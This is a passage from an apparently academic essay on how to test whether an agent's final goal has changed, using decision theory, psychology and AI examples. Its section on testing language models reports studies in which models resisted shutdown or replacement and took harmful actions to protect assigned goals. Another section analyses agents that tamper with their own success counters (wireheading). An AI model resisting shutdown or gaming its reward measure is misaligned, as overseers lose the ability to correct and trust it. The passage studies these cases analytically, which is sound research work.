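An agent may keep to an old means because looking for a new one costs too much. Stigler and Becker work this out for a shopper who searches for a good price and then keeps buying from the same shop until she searches again. If a search costs C, the price she finds is p, and the price she pays drifts up by a fraction δ with each purchase, she does best to make about

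r = √(2C / δp)

purchases between searches. With a search costing $10, a price of $5 and a drift of 1%, r is 20. She may look loyal to the shop through all 20 purchases, but if a friend tells her about a cheaper one, she will switch.

Sometimes switching to a new means causes a loss. Suppose the paperclip machine now loses 10,000 paperclips a year by running its steel mill, while closing the mill would mean a one-time loss of 50,000. The machine should close the mill if the factory has ten years left, but keep it and lose only 30,000 if the factory has three. Stigler and Becker give a similar reason why lasting changes in circumstances usually affect the young more than the old, who have less time to benefit from learning new ways.

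The means may also serve a second end that we don't know about. For example, the farmer may walk to A partly because her sister lives beside it. We can check this by telling her that her sister will be away, but there could always be another end we haven't thought of. If an agent keeps pursuing something through all these tests, it probably values that thing for its own sake, though we infer this only by elimination.

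The test can also mislead in the other direction, because news can make an agent stop valuing something it valued for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses her taste for social events after learning from a letter that someone she loves has died. Information caused the change, but the letter contained nothing about what social events lead to, so she would count as having a new fundamental preference.

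Withdrawing the news helps to distinguish the two cases. If the farmer learns that the neighbour was wrong about the well, she goes back to A. If the letter turns out to be about a stranger and its reader still doesn't want to see anyone, her final goal has probably changed. If she wants to see people again, the evidence is less clear, because good news can change a final goal too.

### Means that become ends

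The psychologist Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. He called this functional autonomy, because the new motive no longer depends on the one it grew out of. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on hoarding when he no longer needs to. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work loses him money.

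He also cites animal experiments. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short one. In another study, an experimenter twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still made a great many cleaning movements.

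The animal experiments are weaker evidence of new final goals than Allport's stories about people, because a habit can outlast its purpose without becoming a goal. An agent with a goal will look for new ways to reach it and give up other things for it. If the banker buys a boat and turns down a profitable meeting to sail it, he seems to want to be at sea. We could test the rats similarly by blocking the long path and seeing whether they work to get back to it.

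Even the human cases can be explained without a change of final goal. Allport's musician starts practising because somebody insulted his playing, and later loves his instrument more than anything. Stigler and Becker could say that he always wanted musical enjoyment and that practice made it easier for him to get. If so, he should lose interest when an injury takes away his skill. If he would still give up a great deal to play badly, that would favour Allport's view that playing has become a goal in itself.

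Where Allport is right, the final goal has changed. But this is not a claimed exception, because the old goal gave no reason for the change. The young sailor took the job for the wages, and his love of the sea was a side effect. It would have been a claimed exception if he had foreseen that loving the sea would make him a better-paid sailor and had set out to love it for that reason.

Someone can want the same thing both as a means and as an end. Strohmaier and Messerli's example is a citizen who prefers democracy for itself and also because she thinks it reduces corruption. Suppose she gives democracy 5 points for its own sake and clean government 10, and thinks the probability of clean government is 0.7 with democracy and 0.4 without it. Democracy is worth 5 + (0.7 − 0.4) × 10 = 8 points more to her than the alternative. If she learns that it makes no difference to corruption, it is still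 worth 5, so she still supports it. A test that only checked whether she had stopped supporting it would miss the loss of the 3 points it was worth as a means. We should ask how much she would give up for democracy before and after she learns this.

A means can also be part of the end. Suppose a walker wants to walk the whole of a coastal path, and today's stage runs between two dull towns. If we tell her that a bus covers the same distance in ten minutes, she will refuse it, which might suggest that she values this stage for its own sake. But if a landslide closes the rest of the path for good, she may well skip it. The stage mattered because a walk without it would not have been the whole path. To test for this, we have to take away the rest of the whole and see whether the agent still wants the part. (If she had wanted only "a good long walk" and then settled on the coastal path, she would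 have made a vague end specific, which is a matter of interpretation.)

### Wireheading

An agent that tampers with its own measure of success seems to have replaced its final goal with something that was only a means. Miller and colleagues describe an agent, supposedly built to promote some goal X, that records its progress in an internal memory unit called a utilometer. The agent discovers that it can raise the reading directly and stops pursuing X.

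They argue that X can't have been the agent's final goal, because the tampering is a disaster when judged by X. The agent must have wanted a high reading all along. Promoting X was its means of getting one, and tampering is an easier means.

Suppose the paperclip machine can either make a million paperclips, which its counter will record, or make none and rewire the counter to show a billion. The first option scores a million whether the machine's final goal is paperclips or a high reading. The second scores nothing if the goal is paperclips and a billion if it is a high reading. A machine that rewires its counter has changed its means, like the farmer who goes to the other well, and its designers were wrong about its final goal.

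This reasoning assumes that the machine understands what rewiring will do and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent doesn't judge the result by its present goal, so if it rewrites its utility function to get an easy maximum, its decision rule explains the change. An agent that misunderstands the effects of tampering might also tamper by mistake. So Miller and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible for a competent agent of the usual kind, but the tampering alone doesn't establish it.

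We could look for better evidence before the machine can tamper with the counter. Suppose we tell it that the counter has jammed at its highest possible reading and will stay there whatever happens. A machine that wants paperclips will keep making them, and may repair the counter because it needs to know how many it has. A machine that wants a high reading will stop, because making more paperclips can't raise the reading.

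### Testing language models

The same question arises about language models that resist being switched off or replaced. Staying in operation might be a final goal for them or a means of finishing their work.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses. In one version of the training data, the response to "Are you alive?" denied that the model was biologically alive, then said its continued operation mattered because shutting it down would lose the context it had built up and leave work unfinished. Another version removed the model's personal stake but still recommended keeping it running and mentioned the practical losses.

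The researchers then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation. Training on the fuller responses produced the strongest self-preservation. But both kinds of response included practical reasons for keeping the model running, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison can't isolate the effect of including reasons.

The result also doesn't show whether the models treated survival as a means or an end. To test this, we could tell a model that its replacement will receive all its accumulated context and finish its work. If the model cared about survival only because it would otherwise lose that context and leave the work unfinished, it should stop objecting. Some of the migration scenarios might come close to this test, but the reported result is an average over all the scenarios, which could hide a difference between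 them. The model's actions would also be better evidence than the reasons it gives, because its training included examples of giving those reasons.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies conflicts in which a model can preserve its assigned goal only by doing some harm. The means and the end are easier to separate in this kind of conflict. The paper contrasts it with most earlier work on models' priorities, which compares values of the same kind. If a model does the harm only to protect its goal, it should stop when it learns that the goal is safe anyway. Even if it does stop, the model might be pursuing the assigned goal only as a means of following instructions.

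The question's format could also affect the answer. The same paper cites earlier research in which models' priorities shifted when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. We should therefore use the same format before and after giving a model the news, or we might mistake the effect of a new format for the model dropping a subgoal.

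## Testing for a change in how the agent decides

An agent that starts keeping its promises may have come to value keeping them, or may only have changed how it decides. We have to tell these apart to judge an exception that Omohundro and Bostrom both listed, in which an agent adopts a new value so that others will believe its threats or promises.

### A promise to Alice

Miller and colleagues describe a two-period game between a machine and a person called Alice. The machine promises Alice a reward for cooperating. Alice decides whether to cooperate, and if she does, the machine decides whether to give her the reward. Suppose the machine wants only paperclips. It gets 100 if Alice cooperates and 10 if she doesn't, and giving her the reward would reduce its total by 20.

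Once Alice has cooperated, the machine already has 100 paperclips. Paying her would leave it with 80, so it breaks its promise and keeps them all. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't cooperate, and the machine gets 10 paperclips instead of the 80 it would have had if she could trust it.

The machine could earn her trust in at least three ways.

- It could post a bond, by handing 30 paperclips to a third party who will return them if the machine pays Alice and destroy them if it doesn't.
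- It could acquire a disposition to carry out whichever plan was best beforehand. Before Alice chose, a plan to pay was worth 80 and a plan not to pay was worth 10, because she would have seen through it.
- It could add a term to its utility function that subtracts 30 points for a broken promise.

Here is how the machine scores its two options after Alice has cooperated, using whatever goal it has by then.

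| | Paying Alice | Not paying | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 80 | 100 | Nothing |
| Bond | 80 | 70 | Circumstances |
| Disposition | 80 | 100 | Decision rule |
| New term | 80 | 70 | Final goal |

If Alice knows about the bond, the disposition or the new term, she cooperates, and the machine pays her and ends up with 80 paperclips. But only the new term changes the machine's final goal. With the bond, the machine ranks outcomes as before and still picks the option it ranks highest. With the disposition, it would still rather have 100 paperclips than 80, and it would keep the reward if we restored its old decision rule. With the new term, the machine would pay even if we restored its old beliefs, decision rule and interpretation, because it now ranks 80 paperclips and a kept promise above 100 paperclips and a broken one.

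A machine that meets Alice repeatedly might need none of these. Suppose they play every month, and the machine has a monthly discount factor of γ. If it breaks its promise, it gains 20 now and loses 70 in every later month. It does better to pay when 70γ/(1 − γ) is more than 20, which means γ must be above 2/9, and keeping promises is then just a subgoal.

Miller and colleagues point out that reputation won't always prevent cheating, because the gain may be too large. They also think reputation is less effective when a machine can rewrite its own goals. A machine that had cheated could win back trust by making itself honest afterwards, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Once everyone knows a machine could make itself honest, others will take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

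### Why change the goal at all?

Miller and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. If a new goal U′ would make the machine behave better, as judged by U, why doesn't the machine just behave that way and keep U?

Let π′ be the policy the machine would follow if its goal were U′. The policy has to cover situations that never arise, because Alice's choice depends on what the machine would do if she cooperated. Let V(π) be the expected utility of a policy π as measured by U. If the rest of the world responds only to the machine's policy, adopting U′ is worth V(π′). But if the machine can also follow π′ while keeping U, then

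V(π′) ≤ max V(π)

where the maximum is over all the policies it can follow with U. The best option that keeps U is therefore at least as good as the best option that replaces it, so U never recommends the replacement. In the game with Alice, π′ is the policy of promising and paying. It is worth 80 paperclips, and the machine with the disposition already follows it without wanting anything new.

This redundancy argument doesn't apply if others respond to the goal itself, as when someone with a goal scanner threatens an agent that won't change its goal. Alice only wants to know whether the machine will pay her, so this exception doesn't cover her case.

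The argument also assumes that the machine can bind itself to any policy. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can't, because it reconsiders at each step. It can resolve to pay Alice, but when the time comes, not paying will leave it with more paperclips, so it won't pay. It therefore can't follow the policy of promising and paying while it keeps U, and the best it can get is 10. If such a machine can edit its utility function and nothing else, adding the term about promises is the better choice by U, because 80 is more than 10. This change fully meets the standard for a claimed exception and is a real revision.

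Whether adding the new term is the best choice under U therefore depends on what else the machine can change. A machine that can add a line to its utility function can probably also rewrite the code that chooses its acts. If so, it can get 80 paperclips either way, and adding the term is at best tied with rewriting the code under U.

The new term may also lead the machine to waste paperclips, by its old goal, in other situations. A machine with this term would give up as many as 30 paperclips to keep a promise that everyone else had forgotten. A disposition to carry out the best plan would not lead to this, because the best plan doesn't include keeping forgotten promises. We could try to write the same limits into the new term, but the more exactly the term reproduced the best plan by U, the less reason there would be to have it.

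### Dispositions it pays to have

Philosophers asked similar questions about people well before anyone asked them about machines. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two ways of choosing. A straightforward maximizer always does what best satisfies her preferences. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate in return, and only if she benefits enough from it. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer, because others would offer her opportunities they would deny a straightforward one.

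He didn't assume that people can read each other perfectly. He assumed that we are "translucent", meaning that others can judge our dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. We can work out how well Alice needs to judge the machine. Suppose she recognizes a trustworthy machine with probability p, and mistakes an untrustworthy one for a trustworthy one with probability q. The trustworthy machine expects 10 + 70p paperclips and the untrustworthy one expects 10 + 90q, so being trustworthy is better if

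p / q > 9/7

If Alice recognizes trustworthy machines 90% of the time, the machine should be trustworthy as long as she is fooled less than 70% of the time. Gauthier's condition is harder to meet because each person acts without knowing what the other will do, so a constrained maximizer can lose out by cooperating with someone who doesn't. The machine doesn't face this risk because Alice chooses first.

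A constrained maximizer has the same preferences as before, and she knows she could satisfy them better this time by cheating. Gauthier thought that keeping the agreement is still rational, because it follows from a disposition that was rational to acquire.

Derek Parfit disagreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally, but that the resulting acts are still irrational. He called such cases "rational irrationality". The disagreement is about which acts count as rational, and the final goal stays the same whichever view is right.

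Parfit's best-known example draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had shown in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to act sensibly can be an advantage. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man has called the police, but they are some way off, and he fears the robber will kill the whole family anyway to avoid being identified. So he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. When the robber threatens the children, the man says he loves them and asks the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

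If the man still loves his children, he ranks their survival as highly as before, but the drug has stopped him from acting on that ranking. A different drug could have changed his final goal by making him stop caring about them for an hour. It would have protected the children equally well, because the robber only needs to see that threats don't work. Without either drug, the man couldn't decide to ignore the threats, since he would give in as soon as the robber pointed the gun at a child. So if the only drug in the house were the one that stopped him caring, his love for his children would give him a reason to take it.

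Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows that a firm resolution can do little for an agent that reconsiders. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

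You would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions at will and need reasons for the act we intend. His rules also exclude outside arrangements, such as promising to give away the money if you don't drink, which would work like the machine's bond.

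In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent disposed to carry out the best plan can intend to drink the toxin, and it does drink it the next day. It gets a million dollars and an upset stomach. An agent that valued carrying out its resolutions as an end in itself could also win the money. The puzzle therefore gives an ordinary maximizer a reason to change either its decision rule or its goal, but it doesn't favour changing the goal over changing the rule.

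### When a decision rule recommends its own replacement

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act it expects to cause the best results. It will sometimes want to stop following the theory.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars. You can take the opaque box or both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't affect what is already in them, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box is also the policy that looks best beforehand.

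Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and a causal agent learns about the game the day before the prediction. If the agent stays as it is, it will take both boxes and can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Because the rewrite causes the predictor to make a different prediction, the agent should choose it under its own decision theory. The rewrite changes the agent's decision rule but not its goal of getting money.

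Under the replacement rule, the causal agent will cooperate only with predictors that scan it after the rewrite. If a predictor scanned the agent last week and based its prediction on that scan, a rewrite now couldn't change the prediction, so the agent has no reason to make itself take one box in that case. An agent that judged policies from a standpoint before either scan would treat both predictors alike.

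Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties an agent keeps when it can modify itself, and sketches some basic results for versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best from an earlier standpoint and then follows it, whatever it has learned since. It therefore has less need to bind its future choices than a causal agent does.

Even here, a new decision rule may not be the right explanation of new behaviour. Cooper and colleagues consider whether you should believe that you might be in a simulation, which the predictor is running to find out what you will do. Let s be the probability that you are. If you are in the simulation, taking one box causes the real box to contain a million dollars. If you aren't, taking one box costs you a thousand. A causal agent that cares how much money the real person gets should take one box if

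s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which is true whenever s is more than 1/1,001, or just under one in a thousand. An observer might see the agent switch from two boxes to one and suspect that it had adopted evidential decision theory, or had stopped caring about the extra thousand dollars. But the agent might have changed nothing except its beliefs about where it was.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that an agent might adopt altruistic goals, but whether it would do so also depends on its decision rule. Suppose the paperclip machine follows evidential decision theory and believes that a machine in a distant galaxy reasons just as it does, but wants staples. Each can give up one unit of what it wants to make three units of what the other wants. The machine can't influence its counterpart, but making the staples would be evidence that its counterpart is making paperclips, so it would expect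 to gain three paperclips for the one it gave up.

The agent could adopt a final goal that includes staples, and choosing to do so would be the same kind of evidence. But as Bostrom noted, acting as if it had such a goal would work equally well, so the redundancy argument applies. This time the agent doesn't need to bind itself, because its decision rule recommends making staples whenever it chooses.

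The exception is when the machine finds out what its counterpart has done before it chooses. If it learns that its counterpart has already made the paperclips, its own choice is no longer evidence about whether they get made, so an evidential agent will stop making staples, but a machine that had come to value staples would keep making them. If the machine expects to be in this position, acting as if it were altruistic gives the same result only if it can commit itself before it looks.

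### Using a utility function as a program

An agent may adopt a new utility function only because that is a convenient way to write down a policy. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) discusses an example from Raub, who built on an idea of Amartya Sen's. Two players send representatives to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both representatives cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one representative defects, its player gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Representatives who maximize these payoffs both defect.

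Raub lets each player give their representative a different utility function, which both representatives can see. In the new function, mutual cooperation is worth 4 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 3. A representative with this function wants to cooperate if the other one cooperates and to defect if the other one defects. If both players use it, mutual cooperation is stable, and we can reasonably expect their representatives to choose it.

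Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as using utility functions as a programming language. The players could get the same result without a new ranking of outcomes if each submitted a program that cooperates when the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. In both cases, the players still judge the result by their original payoffs, and they chose the new utility function for what it would make the representatives do.

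Miller and colleagues' bargaining examples work the same way. Two agents have $100 to split, and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them has a utility function that makes any share below $80 a disaster, the other will probably let it have $80. A visible policy of refusing less than $80 would work equally well. It would also fail in the same situation, since two agents who both insist on $80 get nothing.

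Binding itself to the wrong policy leaves an agent worse off, whether it does so through a goal or a disposition. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave if it knows the castle is strong, destroy the castle if it knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if it doesn't know. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the agent can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The agent then loses 50 on average. If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, so the agent loses 20.

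For promises and threats, then, a new final goal has to do something that a new decision rule couldn't. That could happen if the agent can't change its decision rule, or if others can't check the rule. Miller and colleagues suggest that machines might agree to run a program that inspects their code and reveals only their utility functions. If Alice relied on such a program, the machine with the new term would get 80 paperclips, but the machine with the disposition would get 10 because she would see only an ordinary paperclip maximizer.

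Alice would do better to ask for a program that also revealed the decision rule. She needs to know the rule even to trust the machine with the new term, because she can't predict what a machine will do from its utility function alone. So signalling and commitment are a real exception, but one that depends on limits that capable agents would have good reason to remove. If an agent can bind itself to a policy and let others verify this, its old goal gives it no reason to adopt a new one.

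The same applies to the retaliation that Omohundro described. Suppose the machine threatens to punish Alice if she doesn't cooperate, and punishing her would use up 5 paperclips. Without a commitment, the machine won't punish her, and she knows it. If it had a visible disposition to carry out its threats, she would cooperate to avoid the punishment, and the machine would never lose the paperclips. A new desire for revenge would deter her just as well, but the machine might go on wanting revenge when there was nobody left to deter.

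### Surrogate goals

A more recent proposal is to add a surrogate goal to an agent's final goal so that threats do less harm when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first blog post about them in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that adds a meaningless term V to its utility function U, so that it cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants to extort money from the agent can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening its life. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a platinum sphere rather than the agent's death.

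Suppose a rival demands 30 paperclips from our machine and threatens to destroy 100 if it refuses. The rival would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. The machine gives in 60% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat when the machine refuses. The machine expects to lose 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58 paperclips. If the rival instead threatens to make the sphere, would also lose 5 by doing so, and the machine gives in equally often, the machine expects to lose only 18. The rival expects to gain 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 in both cases, so it has no reason to object.

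Baumann lists several conditions that a surrogate goal has to meet. It shouldn't interfere with the agent's other aims, so it should concern something that hardly ever happens, or become active only when someone makes a threat. The rival has to believe that the agent has the goal. Threatening the surrogate goal should be about as attractive to the rival as threatening the original one. If it were more attractive, the agent would face more extortion. If it were less attractive, rivals might punish agents for adopting surrogate goals, probably by attacking what those agents originally cared about.

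If the machine really adopts U + V, its final goal has changed. It would rank a world with the sphere below an otherwise identical world without it, even after we restored everything else. Adopting U + V scores higher on U than doing nothing, because it saves 40 paperclips. But it doesn't score higher than a policy of responding to threats about the sphere exactly as the machine would respond to threats about paperclips.

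The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, draws this distinction in its research agenda. It calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if the agent is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. A surrogate goal is one way to get such a policy, and the Center notes that an agent can have such a policy without broadly changing its preferences. Similarly, Baumann says an updateless agent will act like a U + V maximizer in response to certain threats if that is the best policy by U.

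An ordinary maximizer can't do this, for the same reason that it can't keep its promise to Alice. When the rival threatens to make the sphere, the maximizer loses 30 paperclips by giving in and none by refusing, so it refuses. The rival will foresee this and threaten the paperclips instead.

Adopting a real surrogate goal also creates problems that the policy avoids. Baumann points out that an agent that truly dreads the sphere has a reason to hide this from potential threateners. It may also want to remove the surrogate goal, or adopt another one to protect itself from threats about the sphere. He suggests that the agent could also value keeping its modified utility function. An agent that only follows a concession-equivalent policy loses nothing when someone makes a sphere, so it doesn't need protection from threats to make one.

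There may still be a practical reason to use a real goal. An agent that knows the threats against it are harmless might be tempted to demand more when it bargains, and others would then refuse to go along with the arrangement. To reassure them, the agent has to show that its demands are no higher than they would otherwise have been. The agenda leaves open whether an AI system's owners could do this by giving it a surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it, since others would then only have to verify the goal. If that is much easier than verifying a policy, adopting a surrogate goal would be a real revision justified by U.

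In many versions of the proposal, nobody changes their own goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both commissions demand it, the countries fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one demands it, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1.

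The countries could instead tell their commissions to make demands without raising an army, and to treat a clash of demands as though it were worth −3. The commissions should then bargain exactly as they would have before. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and the result is worth 1 to each country by its own standards. Each country gives these instructions only if the other does, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded.

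Oesterheld and Conitzer's main point is that the countries can know this is an improvement without knowing how the commissions bargain. Suppose, for example, that each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.75 under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones.

The commissions have goals that the countries don't share, but neither country has revised its own goals. Likewise, an agent that designs a successor with a surrogate goal hasn't revised its own goal, as long as the original agent continues to exist and judges the results by U. If the agent rewrites itself instead, the agent that judged by U no longer exists, so the change is a real revision. Giving delegates a new utility function is also only one option. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni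 and colleagues, 2024) constructs programs that bargain as they otherwise would but, if the negotiation fails, replace the result with one that is better for everyone.

An experiment with language models shows how a system can respond to threats as though it had a surrogate goal without having one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wanted models to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an equally expensive threat to harm the person they worked for. They wrote 101 scenarios and compared several methods of achieving this.

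One method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had originally responded to ordinary threats. A third method used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it replaced that threat with an ordinary one. Finally, it responded to the rewritten scenario, in a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals or show that the scenario had been changed.

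Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. With three prompts, the model that makes the final decision doesn't need any preference about burning money. The system as a whole gives in to harmless threats because it mistakes them for harmful ones. In the four-part model, the method changes what the deciding model believes about its situation but not its ranking of outcomes.

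The researchers also tested whether the models would try to prevent money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. They counted such attempts as an unwanted side effect, but we would also expect them from a model that had come to care about burned money in general. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects overall, because it leaves the model's response unchanged unless it detects a threat. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt had mixed results, with strong side effects for some models and tests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones.

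### A promise nobody could check

We can use a similar test on the machine that made a promise to Alice by asking whether it would pay to avoid breaking a promise when nobody could detect the breach or have predicted it. If someone could detect the breach, the machine might pay to get back a bond or protect its reputation. If Alice could have predicted it, the machine might pay because paying was part of the best plan.

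Suppose Alice decided whether to cooperate by tossing a coin, so nothing about the machine affected her choice. She asked it to send the reward to a cousin who knows nothing about it, and she will never check. A machine that wants only paperclips keeps the 20 paperclips, even if it has posted a bond, because the third party can't find out. A machine that carries out the plan that was best beforehand also keeps them, because the best plan for a case like this was not to send the reward. The machine with the new term sends the reward, since it would lose 30 points by breaking the promise. We can measure the term by changing how many paperclips the reward takes. The machine would send a reward that took 29 paperclips but not one that took 31.

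A machine might also give up paperclips to keep a promise because it has a cruder disposition, such as a rule never to choose to break one. We can test for this with promises that might fail by accident. Suppose the ordinary post loses half of all parcels. A machine that loses 30 points whenever one of its promises goes unfulfilled would give up as many as 15 extra paperclips to use a courier who never loses a parcel. A machine that only follows the rule has no reason to give up any, because it keeps the rule by posting the parcel. But if the new term penalized only promises that the machine chose to break, a machine with that term would have no reason to use the courier either, and we would have to look inside the machine to tell which disposition it had.

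It is also difficult to convince a real agent that nobody is watching, because the tester is. An agent that suspects a test, or thinks it may be in a simulation, has a reason to hand over the 20 paperclips even if it doesn't value keeping promises. A refusal is therefore more informative than handing them over. If the machine understands the situation and still keeps the paperclips, it probably doesn't value keeping that promise at more than 20 paperclips.

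## Testing for a goal the agent is still learning

An agent can also change what it pursues because it has learned something about its own final goal. This happens to agents with goal pointers, such as the machine whose final goal is whatever the factory's owner wants. From outside, the change can look just like a rewrite of the final goal.

### How a value learner chooses

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a general design for such agents as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward signal. As the reference entry *Value learning* explains, he worried that maximizing particular rewards might not maximize what the designers value. His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed.

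Write h for a complete history of the agent's acts and observations. The value of an act a is then

value of a = Σ P(h | a) · [ Σ P(U | h) · U(h) ]

where the outer sum covers the possible histories and the inner sum covers the candidates. For each history that might follow the act, the agent works out the score that each candidate gives it. It averages these scores, weighting each candidate by the probability it would have at the end of that history. Then it averages over the histories.

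The part in brackets gives each history a single number, so it is itself a utility function, as the forum post *Value learners and wireheading* points out. The agent's overall objective is therefore fixed before the agent learns anything. This differs from redescribing a change afterwards as a fixed higher goal, because the designers write the function down in advance and we can use it to predict what the agent will do while it is still uncertain.

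### Tea or coffee

Suppose a household robot's final goal is to bring its owner the drink she wants. It thinks she wants tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. The right drink scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. If the robot has to choose now, it brings tea, with an expected score of 0.7.

The robot could first look at the kitchen counter, where she usually leaves the right cup for the drink she wants. It expects to find a coffee cup with probability 0.25, which would lower its probability for tea to 0.1, or a tea cup with probability 0.75, which would raise its probability for tea to 0.9. In both cases it would then have a 90% chance of bringing the right drink, compared with 70% without looking, so looking is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

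If the agent finds a coffee cup, it brings coffee. But it still ranks "she wants tea and gets tea" above "she wants tea and gets coffee", and if we gave it back its old probabilities about what she wants, it would bring tea. So its final goal hasn't changed.

The average of the two later probabilities for tea, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present one:

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7

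This holds for any agent that updates its probabilities correctly. The chance that she wants tea is the chance that she wants tea and leaves a coffee cup, plus the chance that she wants tea and leaves a tea cup. The weighted average is the sum of the same two chances. If the robot expected the cup to lower its probability for tea to 0.5 on average, that probability should already be 0.5.

We can use this equality as a test. If an agent is learning about a fixed fact, its present probability should match the average probability it expects to have later. Suppose the robot knows that technicians will set its probability for tea to 0.2 tonight, whatever its owner wants. Its present probability is 0.7 but it expects 0.2 later, so it isn't learning about her wishes.

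The test has to use the agent's own expectations. In this example, the owner leaves out a coffee cup three quarters of the time when she wants coffee, and about one time in 28 when she wants tea. If her husband knows she wants coffee today, he expects the robot's probability for tea to be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3 after it looks for the cup. He can predict which way that probability will move only because he knows what she wants and the robot doesn't.

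An agent can also pass the test without learning anything. A faulty chip might randomly set the robot's probability for tea to 0.1 a quarter of the time and to 0.9 the rest of the time. The average would still be 0.7. To detect this, we could compare the robot's probabilities with what its owner turns out to want. When a working robot gives tea a probability of 0.9, its owner should want tea about nine times in ten. With the faulty chip, she would want it about seven times in ten, whatever probability the robot gave.

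### An uncertain goal or a mixed one

A different robot might value tea and coffee for their own sakes, giving 0.7 points to serving tea and 0.3 to serving coffee, whatever its owner wants. Both robots would bring tea if they had to choose now. We can tell them apart by offering them a look at the counter.

The robot that wants to please its owner would give up as much as 0.2 points to look. Suppose the other robot expects looking to change its weights in the same way, so that it would serve coffee after seeing a coffee cup. By its present weights, looking is worth 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, less than the 0.7 it gets by serving tea now, so it would give up as much as 0.1 points to avoid looking. New weights would be a real change of this robot's final goal, and it has the usual reason to prevent one.

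Designers can build this second kind of agent by accident. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which is right. If it judges its future acts by its present half-and-half weights, each cake or death is worth 0.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, because half the time it would bake one cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does that.

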